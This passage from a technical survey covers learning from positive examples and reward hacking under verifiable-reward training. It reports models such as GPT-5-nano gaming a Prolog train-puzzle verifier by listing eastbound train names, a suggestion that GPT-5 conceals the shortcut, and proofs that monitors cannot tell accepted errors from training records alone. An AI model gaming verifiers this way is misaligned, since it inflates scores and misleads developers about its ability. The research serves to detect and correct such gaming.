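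Only counterexamples from a better judge can correct this, and CAPAL's guarantee assumes one is available. For rules about driving, Chen and colleagues suggest a simulator that searches for trajectories on which the candidate fails. They also tested a judge that missed counterexamples up to 10% of the time, and CAPAL still typically learned the right automaton in 80% to 95% of runs. But these misses were random and independent, so asking again could correct them. A judge that had misread the rule in the same way as the model would miss the same counterexamples every time.

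## Learning from demonstrations without accepting anything forbidden

An owner who cannot check a whole rule, and so cannot supply counterexamples, can usually still show what acceptable behavior looks like. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined a learner that starts from such demonstrations. It receives good examples, which are random cases that the target rule allows, and it may also ask membership queries. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must name a rule that

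- allows nothing the target forbids, and
- allows all but a share ε of the good cases, weighted by how often they occur.

Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that people usually credit Valiant's paper with a different model, probably approximately correct learning, in which the learner sees both allowed and forbidden cases and may make rare mistakes of either kind.

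Valiant's standard suits a learner whose wrong acceptances do more harm than its wrong refusals. If a file agent refuses a permitted deletion, the user can delete the file by hand, but if it deletes the wrong file, the file may be unrecoverable. The automaton learner that tested its candidate on random histories could succeed with a rule that wrongly allowed a deletion after three confirmations, because such deletions were rare. In Valiant's model, that rule fails however rare the deletions are.

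The ban on wrong acceptances also covers every case, including kinds that never appeared in the demonstrations. If the agent's circumstances change, the learned rule may reject much more than before, but it still allows nothing forbidden. This guarantee assumes that the hypothesis class contains the target and that the judge's answers were right.

Another advantage is that nobody has to specify how often forbidden cases occur. Hanneke and colleagues quote Valiant, who remarked in an early defense of the model that someone studying the attributes of elephants may prefer not to discuss those of non-elephants. Similarly, an agent's logs show how often it does each permitted thing, but there is no natural frequency for the harmful things it might do.

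### Valiant's learner at work

Valiant's learner builds the earlier release rule, "tests and approval, or emergency and signature", one term at a time. It uses the method that Angluin later used, but with random good examples instead of counterexamples. It starts with a rule that allows nothing. When the rule doesn't cover a good example, the learner uses membership queries to reduce that example to a new term, which it adds to the rule.

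The learner never allows a forbidden release, because the judge has confirmed that each term is enough without the other conditions, and in this class an extra condition can't make an allowed release forbidden. By Valiant's bound, 1,321 good examples and eight questions are enough for the learner to allow 99% of good releases with 99% confidence. If emergencies account for fewer than 1% of good releases, the learner may refuse all of them and still meet the 99% target.

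The learner could also learn this rule without asking questions. The rule is equivalent to four requirements: "tests or emergency", "tests or signature", "approval or emergency" and "approval or signature". If the learner knows that each requirement mentions at most two conditions, it can start with all 36 such requirements, including those with negated conditions, and delete each one that a good example violates. It never deletes a true requirement, so again it allows nothing forbidden. Valiant's argument gives a bound of 8,121 examples, about six times the bound with questions.

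Valiant thought some good examples were necessary in general, because if a target allows only one case, finding it without examples would take an exponential search, as with the hidden string. The examples are drawn at random because a teacher who chose them could spell out a program for the rule, using one case as 0 and another as 1.

### What demonstrations alone can teach

A learner that sees only demonstrations may never find the target, even if it eventually sees every good case. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967 for the regular languages, which are the rules that finite automata can express. In his setting, the learner sees an endless stream of good examples and must settle on the target after finitely many. Jha and Seshia later added verifiers to this setting and compared them.

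The difficulty is the same as for the purchasing agent that might have no spending limit. Suppose the rule either limits an agent to some number of deletions or sets no limit. An automaton can express each of these rules. Each time the learner guesses that the limit is the largest number of deletions shown so far, an adversary adds histories with one more. If this goes on forever, the stream is a valid set of demonstrations for "no limit", but the learner never settles on that rule. If the learner stops raising its guess to match, the adversary keeps showing histories within the current limit, and the learner fails to identify it.

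The same class is easy by Valiant's standard. The learner sets the limit at the largest number of deletions it has seen. This limit can't be too high, and 299 examples are enough to cover 99% of good cases with 95% confidence. The learner can meet this standard without knowing whether a limit exists.

Natarajan in 1987 and Shvaytser (1990), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples*, worked out when demonstrations alone are enough for Valiant's standard. Their answer uses two concepts:

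- The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of cases on which its rules produce every combination of yes and no. For deletion limits it is 1. A limit can allow or forbid five deletions, but no limit allows eight and forbids five.
- The *intersection closure* of a class contains every rule that we can form by requiring several of its rules at once. For deletion limits this adds nothing, because requiring two limits is the same as requiring the lower one.

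If each case consists of d bits, a class of rules is learnable from good examples alone exactly when the VC dimension of its intersection closure grows at most polynomially with d. Intersections matter because a learner that can't ask questions can safely allow a case only if every rule consistent with its examples allows it.

For some simple classes, these intersections are too small to be useful. Suppose the target allows everything on one side of a straight line in a plane (a half-plane), and all the good examples lie on a circle on that side. The intersection of all half-planes containing the examples is the polygon with the examples as its corners. This polygon contains no other point of the circle, so even after a million different examples the learner would have to refuse almost every new one. Intersections of half-planes can include any subset of a finite set of points on a circle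 and exclude the rest, so the intersection closure has infinite VC dimension, although the class of half-planes has VC dimension only 3.

### Certifying the examples with a few questions

Hanneke and colleagues worked out which classes become learnable when the learner may also ask questions. Their answer depends on what we can call a *certificate* for a set of good examples, a series of membership queries in which each query may depend on the earlier answers. For any target rule that allows the examples, every rule in the class that fits all the answers must allow all the examples too.

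For the deletion limits, one question is always enough. If the largest example has ten deletions, the learner asks whether ten deletions are allowed. The answer is yes, and every limit that allows ten deletions also allows all the smaller examples. The learner already knew the answer, but the certificate is useful because it condenses any number of examples into one answer.

A class is learnable in Valiant's model exactly when every set of good examples has a certificate of length at most polynomial in d. Without this limit, every class would satisfy the condition, since a learner could ask about all 2^d cases.

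To see why short certificates make a class learnable, suppose the learner draws some good examples, asks the questions in their certificate, and allows exactly the cases that every rule compatible with the answers allows. The target rule is compatible with the answers, so the learner allows nothing forbidden. The learner also allows all of its examples, but it must also allow most of the good cases it hasn't seen.

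A rule learned from enough random examples will probably cover most good cases, because short certificates can lead to only a limited number of rules. With at most k questions about d-bit cases, there are at most 2^((d+1)(k+1)) possible rules. Any particular rule that misses more than a share ε of the good cases has a chance below (1 − ε)^n of covering all n random examples. With ten questions about 40-bit cases, 31,561 examples are therefore enough to cover 99% of good cases with 95% confidence.

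The other direction uses a working learner to build a certificate. Given any set of good examples, Hanneke and colleagues run the learner on random draws from that set and require it to cover only a third of the set. Any rule compatible with the learner's evidence could be the target. If the learner is reliable enough to succeed for all of these rules at once, it can allow only what they all allow. Its questions, together with a question about each example it drew, therefore certify at least a third of the set.

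The process then repeats on the remaining examples. Each round leaves at most two thirds of them, so even a set of 2^40 examples takes at most 70 rounds. The main technical work is showing that a learner for one target at a time can be made reliable for all compatible targets, and that one fixed series of random draws works for every target.

This result concerns the number of examples and questions, not computing time. Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time, and noted that if secure encryption exists, some rules that are easy to compute are not learnable in this sense. The exact characterization also covers only finite sets of cases. For infinite sets, Hanneke and colleagues give separate necessary and sufficient conditions, but no condition that is both.

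### Everything is allowed, except possibly one case

One class contains a rule that allows everything and, for each case, a rule that forbids only that case. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule forbids two cases. The class is very easy to learn approximately. The learner looks at 299 random labelled cases, forbids the case labelled "no" if there is one, and otherwise allows everything. With 95% confidence, the learner's error is at most 1%, because a forbidden case that came up more often than that would probably have appeared in the sample.

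The class is not learnable in Valiant's model. As long as every answer is yes, any case that the learner hasn't seen or asked about could be the forbidden one. A certificate for a million different examples therefore needs a million questions, which makes it no shorter than the list of examples.

There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit cases, so a million yes answers certify about one case in a million. If all good cases are equally common, the learner would have to check more than a trillion of them to cover 99%. Since it is allowed to miss 1% of the good cases, it could refuse a random 1% of all cases, but this would exclude the forbidden one only about 1% of the time. The proof by Hanneke and colleagues implies that no method with a million examples and a million questions does noticeably better.

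The problem is much smaller if the same good cases keep coming up. Suppose an agent's permitted work consists of only 1,000 different actions, some much more common than others. A learner can memorize the actions it sees, which is safe for any target rule and requires no questions. Valiant's bound guarantees that 200,921 examples are enough to cover 99% of the work with 99% confidence, whatever the frequencies. This doesn't contradict the negative result, because a learner in Valiant's model has to succeed for every distribution of good cases, including one in which almost nothing repeats.

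Another solution is a second kind of permission that reveals where the exception is. Hanneke and colleagues construct a class of this kind, which we can picture as an archive. An agent may read every record except a sealed one, number i, and may edit only records numbered i or higher. If each case has 40 bits, one for "read" or "edit" and 39 for the record number, there are about 550 billion records. A learner that asks only about reading would have to find the sealed record by brute force, but if it asks about editing, it can use binary search and find the record in 39 steps.

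Demonstrations alone are not enough to learn this class, since they may all be about reading. Adding membership queries makes it learnable. Hanneke and colleagues note that queries rarely make an unlearnable class learnable. In most models, they only reduce the amount of data or computation needed.

### Rules that add up weighted features

The rules that draw a straight line through a plane are another class that questions make learnable. The general version is called a *halfspace*. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the results and allows a case if the total reaches a threshold. When the features can be any real numbers, Hanneke and colleagues give a learner that uses both good examples and questions. With two features, it works as follows:

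1. The learner draws the smallest convex polygon that contains all the good examples.
2. At one corner of the polygon, it extends the two edges that meet there into a wedge. It closes the wedge with a third line, which gives a triangle around the whole polygon.
3. It asks about the triangle's three corners. If all three are allowed, so is everything inside, because the allowed side of a line contains every point between any two of its points. If not, it tries another corner of the polygon.

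At least one triangle always passes, because neither edge at the polygon corner closest to the target's boundary leads toward that boundary, so the whole wedge between them lies on the allowed side. With m examples, the learner needs at most 3m questions.

In the circle example, the polygon misses every new point, but a triangle around the polygon also covers most of the circle between the examples. Triangles have a small VC dimension, so a triangle that covers enough random examples will also cover most other good cases.

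With d features, the triangle becomes a shape with d + 1 corners. For fixed ε and δ, the number of examples grows roughly as d² and the number of questions as d³, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the algorithm does not run in polynomial time, and it is an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm exists. The corners may also lie far from every demonstration, so the judge must be able to answer questions about unusual cases.

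If every feature is a yes or a no, halfspaces are no longer learnable in Valiant's model. With 40 features, a halfspace can specify a yes or no for each feature, give a case one point per match, and forbid it only if it scores 40. Each such rule forbids exactly one of the 2^40 combinations, and any combination can be the forbidden one. The learner therefore faces the same trillion questions.

The difference comes from which questions the learner may ask. If features could take any value, the learner could set one feature to 1,000 and the rest to one half. A refusal would show that the feature's presence adds to the score, and an acceptance would show that its absence does. Forty such questions would reveal the forbidden combination. But when a feature records only whether, say, a reviewer has approved, a value of 1,000 has no meaning, so the learner can't ask this kind of question.

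### Detecting a language model's false statements

Wrongly accepting something forbidden is closely analogous to a language model's *hallucination*, a fluent but false statement. A model never hallucinates if every statement it can produce is true. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether an automated detector could check this.

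Karbasi and colleagues study a detector that is given a list of candidate rules, each specifying which statements are true. The detector receives an endless stream of true statements that eventually includes every true statement, and it can check whether the language model would produce any particular statement. After each step it guesses whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on. They prove that a detector can succeed exactly when a learner could identify the true rule from the same stream, as in Gold's setting.

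Once a learner has identified the rule, a detector can compare the model's possible statements with it one by one. Conversely, given a detector, a learner can first discard every candidate rule that forbids a statement from the stream. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate, treating it as a language model that produces everything the candidate allows. The detector eventually flags the candidates that allow too much, so the first candidate on the list that passes both checks is eventually the true rule.

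By a theorem Angluin proved in 1980, a learner can identify the rule from demonstrations alone only if each rule in the class has a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its own cases that no strictly narrower rule in the class also allows. For "at most ten deletions", a single history with ten deletions is a tell-tale. "No limit" has none, because any finite set of histories also fits some limit. So if the demonstrations so far contain at most ten deletions, an agent that sometimes makes eleven may be breaking the rule, or may be doing something allowed that the demonstrations have not yet shown. No detector that sees only good examples can always reach the right answer eventually.

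Producing true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Karbasi and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that a generator shown only true statements can eventually produce only new, true ones. The proof applies to any countable list of candidate rules that each allow infinitely many statements. The generator may leave out most true statements, whereas Valiant's learner has to cover most of the good cases.

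Detection becomes possible when the examples also include false statements labelled as false. If the stream eventually includes every statement, correctly labelled true or false, the detector only has to check whether the model would produce any statement labelled false. This works for every countable list of candidate rules. Karbasi and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for training with human feedback, which supplies such negative examples.

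That support is limited because the theorem puts no bound on the number of labels needed. If only one of 1.1 trillion statements is false, people might have to label all the others before they reach it. But people can label only a tiny fraction of the statements a model might make, and some of their labels will be wrong. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples are needed and what effect wrong labels have.

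## Train puzzles and a checker that accepts lists of answers

RLVR replaces human labels with a program's verdicts, but the program may accept the wrong kind of answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in train puzzles.

The goal of each puzzle is to find a rule that separates trains going east from trains going west. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) presents the puzzles in a benchmark called SLR-Bench, which draws on a train exercise that Michalski introduced in 1980. A program picks a hidden rule, generates trains and labels them by that rule. The model receives each train's direction and facts about its cars, such as their color, length and position, and is told that a train's direction depends on its composition. It then has to write, in the programming language Prolog, the shortest rule it can find. The test set has 50 puzzles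 at each of 20 levels. Higher levels have more trains, more kinds of facts and longer hidden rules.

### Two answers to the same puzzle

In one of the smallest puzzles, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. Here are two possible answers and the directions they imply:

| Answer | train0 | train1 | A new train with a red car |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A train goes east if it carries a red car" | east | west | east |
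| "train0 goes east" | east | west | west |

The second answer sends the new train west because Prolog treats whatever it can't derive as false.

The verifier runs each answer on the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels. Both answers get the two labels right, so the verifier accepts them. The list of names therefore stays in the version space, even though it is an unintended rule. A model can also write such a list for any puzzle, however hard, by copying the names of the eastbound trains from the prompt.

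GPT-5-mini answered one puzzle with ten statements, from "train0 is eastbound" to "train9 is eastbound". The prompt had asked for a rule with a condition, but the verifier accepted the list. On another puzzle, GPT-5 did write a rule with a condition, under which a train goes east if it contains car0_1 or one of several other named cars. Each of these cars belongs to a single train, so the rule is still a list of trains.

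Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged GPT-5 to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt calls for a rule in exactly this form. The researchers had no access to the model's reasoning, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Renaming the trains

To detect lists, Helff and colleagues run each answer a second time on a renamed copy of the puzzle. Every train and car gets a new name, but colors, lengths and other attributes stay the same. If train0 becomes t1 and its red car becomes c1, the red-car rule still classifies t1 as eastbound. A list naming train0 classifies no train as eastbound, because no train has that name anymore. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

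A rule that mentions no names gives the same results on both versions, because everything it refers to is unchanged. The test therefore never flags a rule of the intended kind. It needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

But an answer can pass the test without being the hidden rule. In the two-train puzzle, "the first car is red" also fits both labels, and still fits them after the trains are renamed. It differs from the red-car rule on a train with a blue car in front and a red one behind. A model could even list the full composition of each eastbound train instead of its name. The model would be ignoring the request for the shortest rule, but its list would pass both checks as long as no westbound train had the same composition as an eastbound one.

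### Which models wrote lists

The table shows how many shortcuts the models wrote in each half of the benchmark, with 500 puzzles per half. The last column gives the share of puzzles in the hardest quarter (levels 16–20) for which the model found a rule that still worked after renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Genuine rules, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
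| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 0–2% |

In their text, Helff and colleagues give totals of 40 shortcuts in levels 1–10 and 458 in levels 11–20, and counts of 0, 32 and 84 for GPT-5-mini at low, medium and high effort. The table uses their detailed results, which differ by one from some of these figures. GPT-5-nano wrote almost three quarters of all the shortcuts, but the other models' combined total also rose with difficulty, from 4 in levels 1–10 to 128 in levels 11–20.

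Accepting lists of answers can badly distort a benchmark. On the hardest quarter, GPT-5-nano would have scored about 77% with a verifier that checked only the labels, well above GPT-5's 50%. With renaming, GPT-5-nano scores 3%.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in any model that they classify as trained without RLVR. This suggests that RLVR is responsible, but the comparison is weak evidence. OpenAI has not published how it trained its models in the study, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of them had RLVR. They also place three Ministral 3 models in the group without it. *Ministral 3* (2026), the developer's own report, describes reasoning versions that had reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and instruction-following versions that did not. Helff and colleagues call the models they tested reasoning models but don't name the version, so their classification may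 be wrong.

RLVR doesn't always lead to lists either. OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B were both trained with it and wrote none, though OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, wrote 13. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, an undated page from the same research group, covers 56 combinations of model and effort setting, 30 of which produced no shortcuts. One of those 30 is Gemini 3 Flash, which found genuine rules almost as often as GPT-5. All seven combinations with more than 13 shortcuts involve OpenAI models. Whether a model writes lists may depend on which tasks and verifiers its developer used, not simply on whether the developer used RLVR.

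The leaderboard also shows that shortcuts don't always increase with effort. GPT-5-nano wrote 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote 4, 57 and 11. Both models found more genuine rules at each higher setting. Extra effort may therefore first help a model find the shortcut of listing answers, and then help it find the rule instead.

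### Changing only the verifier

A training experiment gives much better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward for answers that got the original labels right, and the other for answers that still worked after renaming. Everything else was the same. During both runs, they tracked the reward each answer would get from each verifier, up to a maximum of 10.

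In the labels-only run, the two scores rose together for about 250 steps. After that, the labels-only score kept climbing while the score with renaming leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

Since only the verifier differed, the experiment shows that a labels-only reward can teach a model to write lists, and that renaming removes the incentive. But it used only one run per verifier and a fairly small 7-billion-parameter model. It also can't show where GPT-5-mini learned to write lists, because Helff and colleagues had only black-box access to the GPT-5 models. All the puzzles come from one benchmark, so lists may be less of a problem in other kinds of reasoning.

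*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers some evidence of similar shortcuts on science benchmarks that grade only the final answer. It conjectures that RLVR encourages models to guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it. Under such a reward, guessing is always better than giving up. Listing trains is also better than giving up when the model can't find a rule, because the list still earns full reward.

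SLR-Bench now includes both verifiers, according to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, a web tool for the renaming test. Developers can therefore train on the puzzles without rewarding lists of names.

### The same record with and without errors

The researchers could see the gap in the labels-only run because they calculated a second score that they did not use in training. Without it, they would have seen only a rising reward. The theory of Moya and colleagues explains why more data from the same verifier would not have helped.

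A *correctness assignment* marks every response to every prompt as correct or wrong. It is *compatible* with the verifier if it marks all rejected responses as wrong. It can mark accepted responses either way, so k accepted responses allow 2^k compatible assignments. Suppose a model can give only three answers to the two-train puzzle:

| Answer | Verdict | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
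| "East if it carries a red car" | accept | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| "train0 goes east" | accept | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| "East if it carries a blue car" | reject | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The benchmark's designers intend B. Under A, the only goal is to label the given trains, so the verifier makes no mistakes.

By Proposition 4.1, a monitor can't detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The proof compares two training runs, one where A is true and one where B is true. Both start from the same model and use the same random choices.

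1. Both runs draw the same first prompt, and the model gives the same response.
2. The verdict depends on the verifier and not on which assignment is true, so both runs receive the same reward and make the same update.
3. The two models are still identical after the update, so the same argument applies to the next step and every step after it. The records never differ.
4. A monitor that sees identical records either raises an alarm in both runs or in neither. It should raise one only under B, so it is wrong in one of the two runs.

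Even if the monitor makes random choices, its probability of raising an alarm is the same in both runs. A monitor that catches accepted errors 90% of the time under B therefore raises a false alarm 90% of the time under A.

Proposition 4.2 concerns a monitor that is given the fact that some accepted responses are wrong and must identify which ones. The proof compares B with C, which reverses B's label on every accepted response. Each has accepted errors, so the fact that errors exist doesn't distinguish them. The records are again identical, so the monitor makes the same prediction about the list under B and C, and that prediction is right under exactly one of them. Its error probabilities under B and C therefore sum to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

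No method that adjusts training using only the record can be guaranteed to make accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely, even if it doesn't have to identify the errors (Proposition 4.3). Under B, the method must make lists less likely without making red-car rules less likely. Under C, it must do the reverse. The record is the same in both cases, so the method makes the same adjustment, which can't satisfy both requirements.

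This applies to common safeguards such as a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, which can prevent an improvement as easily as a deterioration. Moya and colleagues tried another penalty, which discourages the model from moving to points where the reward is very sensitive to small changes. In a simulation with two opposite assignments, adjusting this penalty changed which assignment benefited. Without the penalty, training always reduced errors selectively under the first assignment and never under the second. With the strongest penalty, it never did so under the first and did so less than a quarter of the time under the second.

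Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had used a similar swap in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot can't tell whether this reward is false, or whether it is real and the reward for baking cakes is false. If any corruption of the reward is possible, every true reward has an opposite that would produce the same observations, and a robot that does well under one does badly under the other. The paper defines an agent's loss as how much less reward it gets than an agent that knows the true reward, and proves that every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. To guarantee a smaller loss, an agent needs assumptions about where its reward is reliable, or another source of data.

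### How far the result reaches

One objection is that anyone who reads GPT-5-mini's ten statements can see that they are a list, and that a monitor could see this too, because the responses are part of the training record.

A monitor could succeed on this puzzle without contradicting the propositions. A reader knows from the prompt, or from common sense, that the puzzle asks for a pattern, and this knowledge rules out A and C before any training. Proposition 4.1 requires a monitor that works under every compatible assignment. Propositions 4.2 and 4.3 require success even under C, where lists are right and red-car rules are wrong, an assignment that nobody designing a reasoning benchmark would want. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor with such knowledge can succeed on a particular task.

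The other main assumption is that the verifier never rejects a correct response, although real mathematics checkers often do. Dropping this assumption doesn't weaken the three propositions, because it adds compatible assignments and removes none. The assumption matters more when someone tries to fix the problem, because a model might give fewer accepted errors but become less accurate overall if it also stops giving correct responses that the verifier rejects.

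The designers know that a train's name has no bearing on its direction, so any answer that depends on names is wrong. The renaming test lets a program check for such answers. For the two-train puzzle, the test rules out A and C and leaves B and D. D remains because the hidden rule could be about some other difference between the trains, which would make the red-car rule wrong.

Adding the renaming test creates a new verifier, and the propositions apply to it too. Its record is the same whether or not "the first car is red" counts as correct, and whether or not the designers would accept a list of full train descriptions. Each further distinction needs more information about what the designers want.

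### Audits

If nobody knows in advance which feature of a wrong answer to test for, someone can audit a sample of accepted responses for correctness. Auditing the list in the two-train puzzle rules out A and C, as renaming does. Auditing the red-car rule then decides between B and D.

Each audit of a new response halves the number of compatible assignments, so it takes k audits to determine which of k accepted responses are correct. The propositions don't limit how correctness can vary between lists, so auditing one list gives no information about the others. In practice, an update that makes one list less likely can also make similar lists less likely, because the same model parameters produce them all. A few audits may then correct many responses. But the same parameters also produce the correct responses, so an update against errors may suppress those too.

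Moya and colleagues designed a correction to prevent this. Let p_G be the probability that the model gives a correct response, and p_H the probability that it gives an accepted error. The verifier accepts both, so the probability of acceptance is p = p_G + p_H. Ordinary training changes the parameters in the direction g, in which p rises fastest. Let h be the direction in which p_H rises fastest, which the audits make it possible to estimate. (Strictly, g and h are gradients, so their lengths show how fast the probabilities change.)

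The correction pushes only against h⊥, the part of h perpendicular to g. A small step perpendicular to g leaves the probability of acceptance unchanged, so any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors must go to correct responses.

Theorem 5.1 gives a condition for this to work. With a correction of strength λ, accepted errors become less likely and correct responses more likely whenever

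λ‖h⊥‖² > h · g.

The left side is how fast the correction reduces errors, and the right side is how fast the verifier's reward increases them. If h points in exactly the same direction as g, h⊥ is zero and no λ is large enough. In that case, every change that reduces errors also reduces acceptance.

The theorem also bounds the share of accepted responses that are wrong. As training continues, this bound approaches D/(4λκ), where D is an upper limit on the pressure toward errors and κ measures how effective the correction remains. For example, if D = 1 and λκ = 5, the bound approaches 5%.

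The theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce, and that training follows the exact gradient. A partial set of audits can be enough if the correction still points in roughly the right direction. One way is to audit each accepted response with, for example, 25% probability and give each error found four times the weight. The estimate of h is then right on average, but it becomes noisy when audits are rare.

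### Do audits work in practice?

Moya and colleagues first tested the theory in simulations small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The simulations were *contextual bandits*, problems in which the learner sees a prompt, chooses one response and receives a reward. They used eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected responses.

At the start, the verifier accepted two thirds of the responses. What happened next depended on how many of those were wrong:

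| Accepted responses wrong at the start | Probability of a correct response during training |
|---|---|
| 10% | rose |
| 30% | rose, then fell |
| 50% | fell |

Acceptance rose in all three cases, so a fall in correctness couldn't be detected from the reward. In a simpler example, where a prompt has only one response of each kind, training raises the score of each accepted response in proportion to how often the model already gives it. If the model writes lists twice as often as rules, training reinforces lists twice as fast. This may be one reason the train models wrote more lists on hard puzzles, where they seldom found a rule. But the proportional relationship doesn't always hold, because the effect also depends on which responses share parameters. Changing only the features of the rejected responses changed whether correctness fell.

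With a small neural network and full audits, the correction made correct responses more likely and errors less likely throughout training. Pushing against h without the right-angle step made both correct responses and errors less likely at first. When the audits covered only a small fraction of the errors, many errors remained.

The researchers then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last pair was correct and whose other digits included a mistake, so copying the hint produced an accepted error. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers showed the model examples of correct work, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of RLVR, with or without the correction, and measured the results on new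 prompts:

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| RLVR alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, auditing every accepted response | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, auditing half | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Correction, auditing a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The results are averages over five runs. All four training methods were almost equally successful by the verifier's measure, although one produced a model that was nearly always wrong. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took 72 labels per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them.

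The right-angle step made less difference here than the audits did. After five rounds with full audits, the model was correct on 85.0% of a separate set of prompts with this step and 65.6% without it. By the end, the simpler correction did about as well, getting 98.4% of the test prompts correct. The theory covers exact and continuous training, so the experiment supports it only in broad terms.

The task was also well suited to audits because the researchers had taught the model one main way to cheat, it cheated often, and the audits were always right. Random audits are much less useful against rare errors. If one accepted response in 1,000 were wrong, 72 audits would have only about a 7% chance of including an error, and without one the correction would have no error to correct.

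## Programming tasks and tests that accept wrong programs

In programming tasks, accepted errors arise without anyone planting them. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and all three tests use lists of positive numbers. A program that starts from 0 and switches to any larger number it finds will pass. Given the list −3, −1, it returns 0, which isn't in the list. The test suite is an incomplete oracle, and its error is persistent because rerunning the same tests accepts the program again.

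The evidence is mixed on whether training on such tests makes a model worse. In one careful experiment, weak tests did almost no measurable harm, while in others a lenient verifier ruined the model.

### Training with weak and strong tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained two copies of a model on the same 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The copies differed only in the tests that decided the reward. One had the original tests, about three per task, and the other had the extra tests from an extended version called MBPP+, about 105 per task. The extra tests replaced the original ones, and for most tasks the two sets have no test in common. Each copy trained for 400 steps. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and then with two other model families. All three models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

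Zhang preregistered the main analyses by specifying them in writing before seeing the data, so their results are *confirmatory*. Results from analyses that Zhang chose later are *exploratory* and more likely to reflect chance.

The main confirmatory result is that the weak tests did the first model little harm. Zhang scored both copies on 292 new tasks, using the extra tests for both, and the copy trained on the extra tests passed only 0.20 percentage points more often. With 95% confidence, the true gap is below 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance. But training raised pass rates by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in total, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizable part of that gain.

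An audit before training, which took little compute, also predicted which tasks would produce the errors. For each task, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Both patterns held in the other two families.

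The model also did not learn to exploit the weak tests more over time. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. A preregistered follow-up doubled the training to 800 steps in the other two families and again found no increase. The evidence is weaker for the Llama model, because the follow-up had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

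The exploratory results concern how many of the programs rewarded by the weak tests were wrong. Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, since the extra tests contain mistakes too. So Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives in the first family against written rules and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%. In many other cases, the extra test had rejected correct code, used an input that the task doesn't allow, or run out of time. The share of wrong programs was 68.84% under an early version of the rules, and it fell as Zhang found more defects in the extra tests. In the other families, the shares were 45% and 63%.

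Zhang attributes the lack of growth to training selecting mistakes the models already made. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the same wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' programs that passed the weak tests as among the trained models' passing programs. The models also didn't settle on a single trick. On the task with the largest persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

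The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other copy, although it was no better at programming. A developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated its ability. Training on the original tests may also have done some harm that the average doesn't show. On the new tasks where those tests were weak, this copy did 1.60 points worse in the first family but 1.39 points better in the second, so this exploratory result is only weak evidence of harm.

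### Random and systematic errors

A verifier makes *random* errors if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. Suppose it accepts wrong responses with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b. A correct response then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

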